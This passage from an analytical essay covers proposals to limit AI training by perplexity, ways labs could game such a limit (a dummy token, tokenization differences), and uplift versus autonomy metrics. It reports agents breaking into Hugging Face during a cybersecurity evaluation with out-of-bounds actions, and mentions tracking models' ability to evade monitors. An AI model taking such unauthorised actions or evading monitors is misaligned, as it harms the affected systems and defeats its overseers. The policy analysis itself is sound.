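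Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a proposal for labs to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Labs would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Labs have not agreed on any number.

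Labs may have little time to choose a new headline number. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. At the recent rate, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to the 0.68–0.70 range in two and a half to four months, compared with one and a half to two and a half years at the old rate.

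Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

One is that loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures that Kaplan used, with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

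| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, also differ little in OpenAI's figures. Pachocki had listed advances outside pretraining among the proposal's problems, so this part of Kaplan's reply is largely undisputed.

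Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on pretraining. Ivanov predicted the capability scores of 19 reasoning models with published weights from their release dates and the perplexity of their pretrained models. At a given perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best such models overall. This suggests that a limit could at most halve the pace of progress, with an interval from 35% to 75% of the current pace remaining. The estimate comes from a period when labs could improve both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Progress might slow less than estimated because labs that could improve only reinforcement learning would put more money into it. It might slow more if reinforcement learning runs out of easy gains without better pretrained models.

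Kaplan also objects that a lab could game the limit by making its loss look worse while barely reducing the model's abilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report by a Chinese news site. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

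A lab could do almost as well with a subtler trick, having its model always reserve 10% of the probability for a dummy token that never occurs. Every real token's probability would fall by a tenth, which would add −ln 0.9, or 0.105, to the log-perplexity. GPT-6.2 Astra's figure would rise from 0.761 to 0.866, almost as high as GPT-4.5's. The model would still rank real tokens in the same order, and the lab could ignore the dummy token whenever it used the model.

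Even honest labs can get different numbers because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same passage the same probability, with a total negative log-likelihood of 110. If one splits the passage into 125 tokens and the other into 160, the first has a log-perplexity of 0.88, while the second scores 0.69 and appears to have reached Pachocki's critical range. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive limit would bind Anthropic first. Dividing by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens easily fixes this, and OpenAI staff quickly replied that they had not meant a naive comparison.

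Kaplan's last objection is that if labs limit only pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of training environments, and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit on perplexity could therefore push labs further towards autonomous agents and tasks that can be checked automatically, although nobody in the dispute wants that.

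The dispute shows how a limit reverses the incentives a goal creates. If low perplexity were a goal, labs would work harder on pretraining, and a dishonest lab would make its models look better than they are, for instance by training on the test text. Under a limit, labs have a reason to work on whatever the limit leaves out, and a dishonest lab makes its models look worse than they are. Hidden ability is harder for outsiders to detect than exaggerated ability, because a customer will notice that an overrated processor is slow, but nobody has an obvious reason to complain about a model that is better than it looks. Larsen and colleagues therefore want auditors who can read a lab's training code and data and try to bring out abilities the lab has hidden.

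They also warn that labs would keep discovering better training methods they were not allowed to use. Capabilities could then jump if a lab broke the agreement or someone stole the methods. They still support a perplexity limit because an imperfect standard would cause some delay and could improve over time.

Kaplan would instead track a capability score taken after all training, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, along with a model's ability to evade monitors and how much AI speeds up AI research. If the limit were set on a famous capability index, a lab that deliberately lowered its score to stay under it would also look worse to customers, an advantage that neither side seems to have stressed. But this pressure applies only to released models, and the models that speed up a lab's research may be internal. Faisal reports that Kaplan also wants independent auditors inside the labs to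 check the figures for such models.

This dispute is unusually direct testimony that metrics steer labs. The chief scientists of two leading labs both assume that a shared number could change what they build, and one predicts where the effort would go. But they are discussing a binding commitment to stop at a certain value. A number on a chart or in a launch post isn't binding, so the dispute provides much less evidence about how the time horizon influences labs.

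### Would an uplift metric deliver what people hope for?

Many people who favour uplift metrics hope that AI which helps people will also keep them useful. One reason to doubt this is that people and AI often work poorly together. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams of humans and AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on collaboration, reports that teams tended to do badly when they had to choose an answer and better when they had to make something.

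AI may still have helped the people in those experiments. Suppose a doctor alone gets 60% of diagnoses right, an AI alone 80%, and the two together 75%. The AI has given the doctor an uplift of 15 points, but patients would do better if the doctor left the decision to the AI. Uplift can therefore be high even when the person makes the result worse than the AI's alone.

Newer results on judgment are only slightly more encouraging. *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested ways of combining people and AI on 1,886 questions about knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and spotting deception. In the simplest method, people and the AI answered separately, and confidence was used to decide which answer to trust. This method got 69.3% right, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone, a gain of seven or eight questions.

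The AI got 31.1% of the questions wrong, and the ones people got right among these made up only 8.9% of all questions. Someone who always knew whom to trust would have raised accuracy from 68.9% to 77.8%, but the actual method achieved less than a twentieth of that gain. The main problem was that neither side's confidence reliably showed who was right. Better-calibrated models could help, which is a reason to measure how often models guess. But the possible gain also shrinks as AI improves. Once a model gets 95% of questions right alone, a human partner can add at most five points.

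These experiments measure accuracy on questions with one right answer, but much of the benefit of AI at work comes from saved time or better ideas. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* describes a successful collaboration in science. Researchers trained a model, also called Centaur, on a huge set of choices that people had made in psychological experiments. They then improved an existing human theory by studying the choices that the model predicted correctly and the theory did not. The new theory predicted behaviour as well as the model did, and people could understand it. The model helped researchers find what they had missed, which no autonomy benchmark would have counted. One success doesn't show how often this works, but together with the *CentaurEval* results it suggests that uplift metrics would be most useful for design, research and other open-ended work.

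Uplift can also displace workers. If a team of 100 becomes twice as productive, the company needs only 75 people if customers want 50% more work at the lower price, but 125 if they want 150% more. Employment here depends more on how much extra work customers want than on whether AI helps a person or does the job alone. Augmentation may still have other advantages, such as keeping people skilled and in control, but an uplift score would not measure those unless its designers added them.

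The remaining problem is most serious at the labs. AI researchers who get more uplift from AI build more capable models sooner, including models that need researchers less. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests this is already happening, since the faster progress there comes mainly from AI helping people. A lab that adopted researcher uplift as its headline metric could speed up automation more than one that chased longer time horizons. OpenAI's priorities suggest it would welcome such a metric for this reason. Pachocki believes OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research by focusing on it more, but says it prioritizes automating AI research and alignment research because they seem more urgent. This is a rare public example of a lab passing up gains in a field with famous benchmarks, and OpenAI attributes the choice to its own goals.

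### Why keep measuring autonomy

If an uplift metric replaced the time horizon, people would overlook some risks. An agent that acts without supervision can do harm whether or not it is useful as a partner. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Pachocki writes that they respected a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that were clearly out of bounds. No one was working alongside them, so there was no uplift for a study to measure. Epoch AI notes that cybersecurity benchmarks were arguably already alarming before the incident.

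Autonomy metrics can also give warning that AI is starting to improve AI without people. Epoch AI argues that a good set of benchmarks for AI research would be a leading indicator of runaway progress. Uplift would be a poor substitute once AI starts working alone. Suppose a researcher used to finish four projects a year and now finishes 12 with AI, a threefold uplift. If the AI then starts running 50 more projects on its own, a study that tracks the researcher's own work will still show a threefold uplift.

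Workers also have a reason to want autonomy metrics. According to Epoch AI's polling, people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task. If they started handing over whole tasks, that would be an early sign of greater disruption to jobs. Measuring what AI can do alone could help people see that disruption coming before it appears in employment figures.

The existing autonomy tests have gaps. Epoch AI points out that the most important AI research happens inside companies that outsiders can't observe well, and that testing at a realistic scale takes a lot of computing power. A model that improves at a task through repeated attempts could also become more capable after release than any earlier test showed. These are reasons to improve autonomy tests and run them inside the labs, but labs can do both without making a longer time horizon the result they advertise. Safety assessors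 need that number even if customers don't see it.
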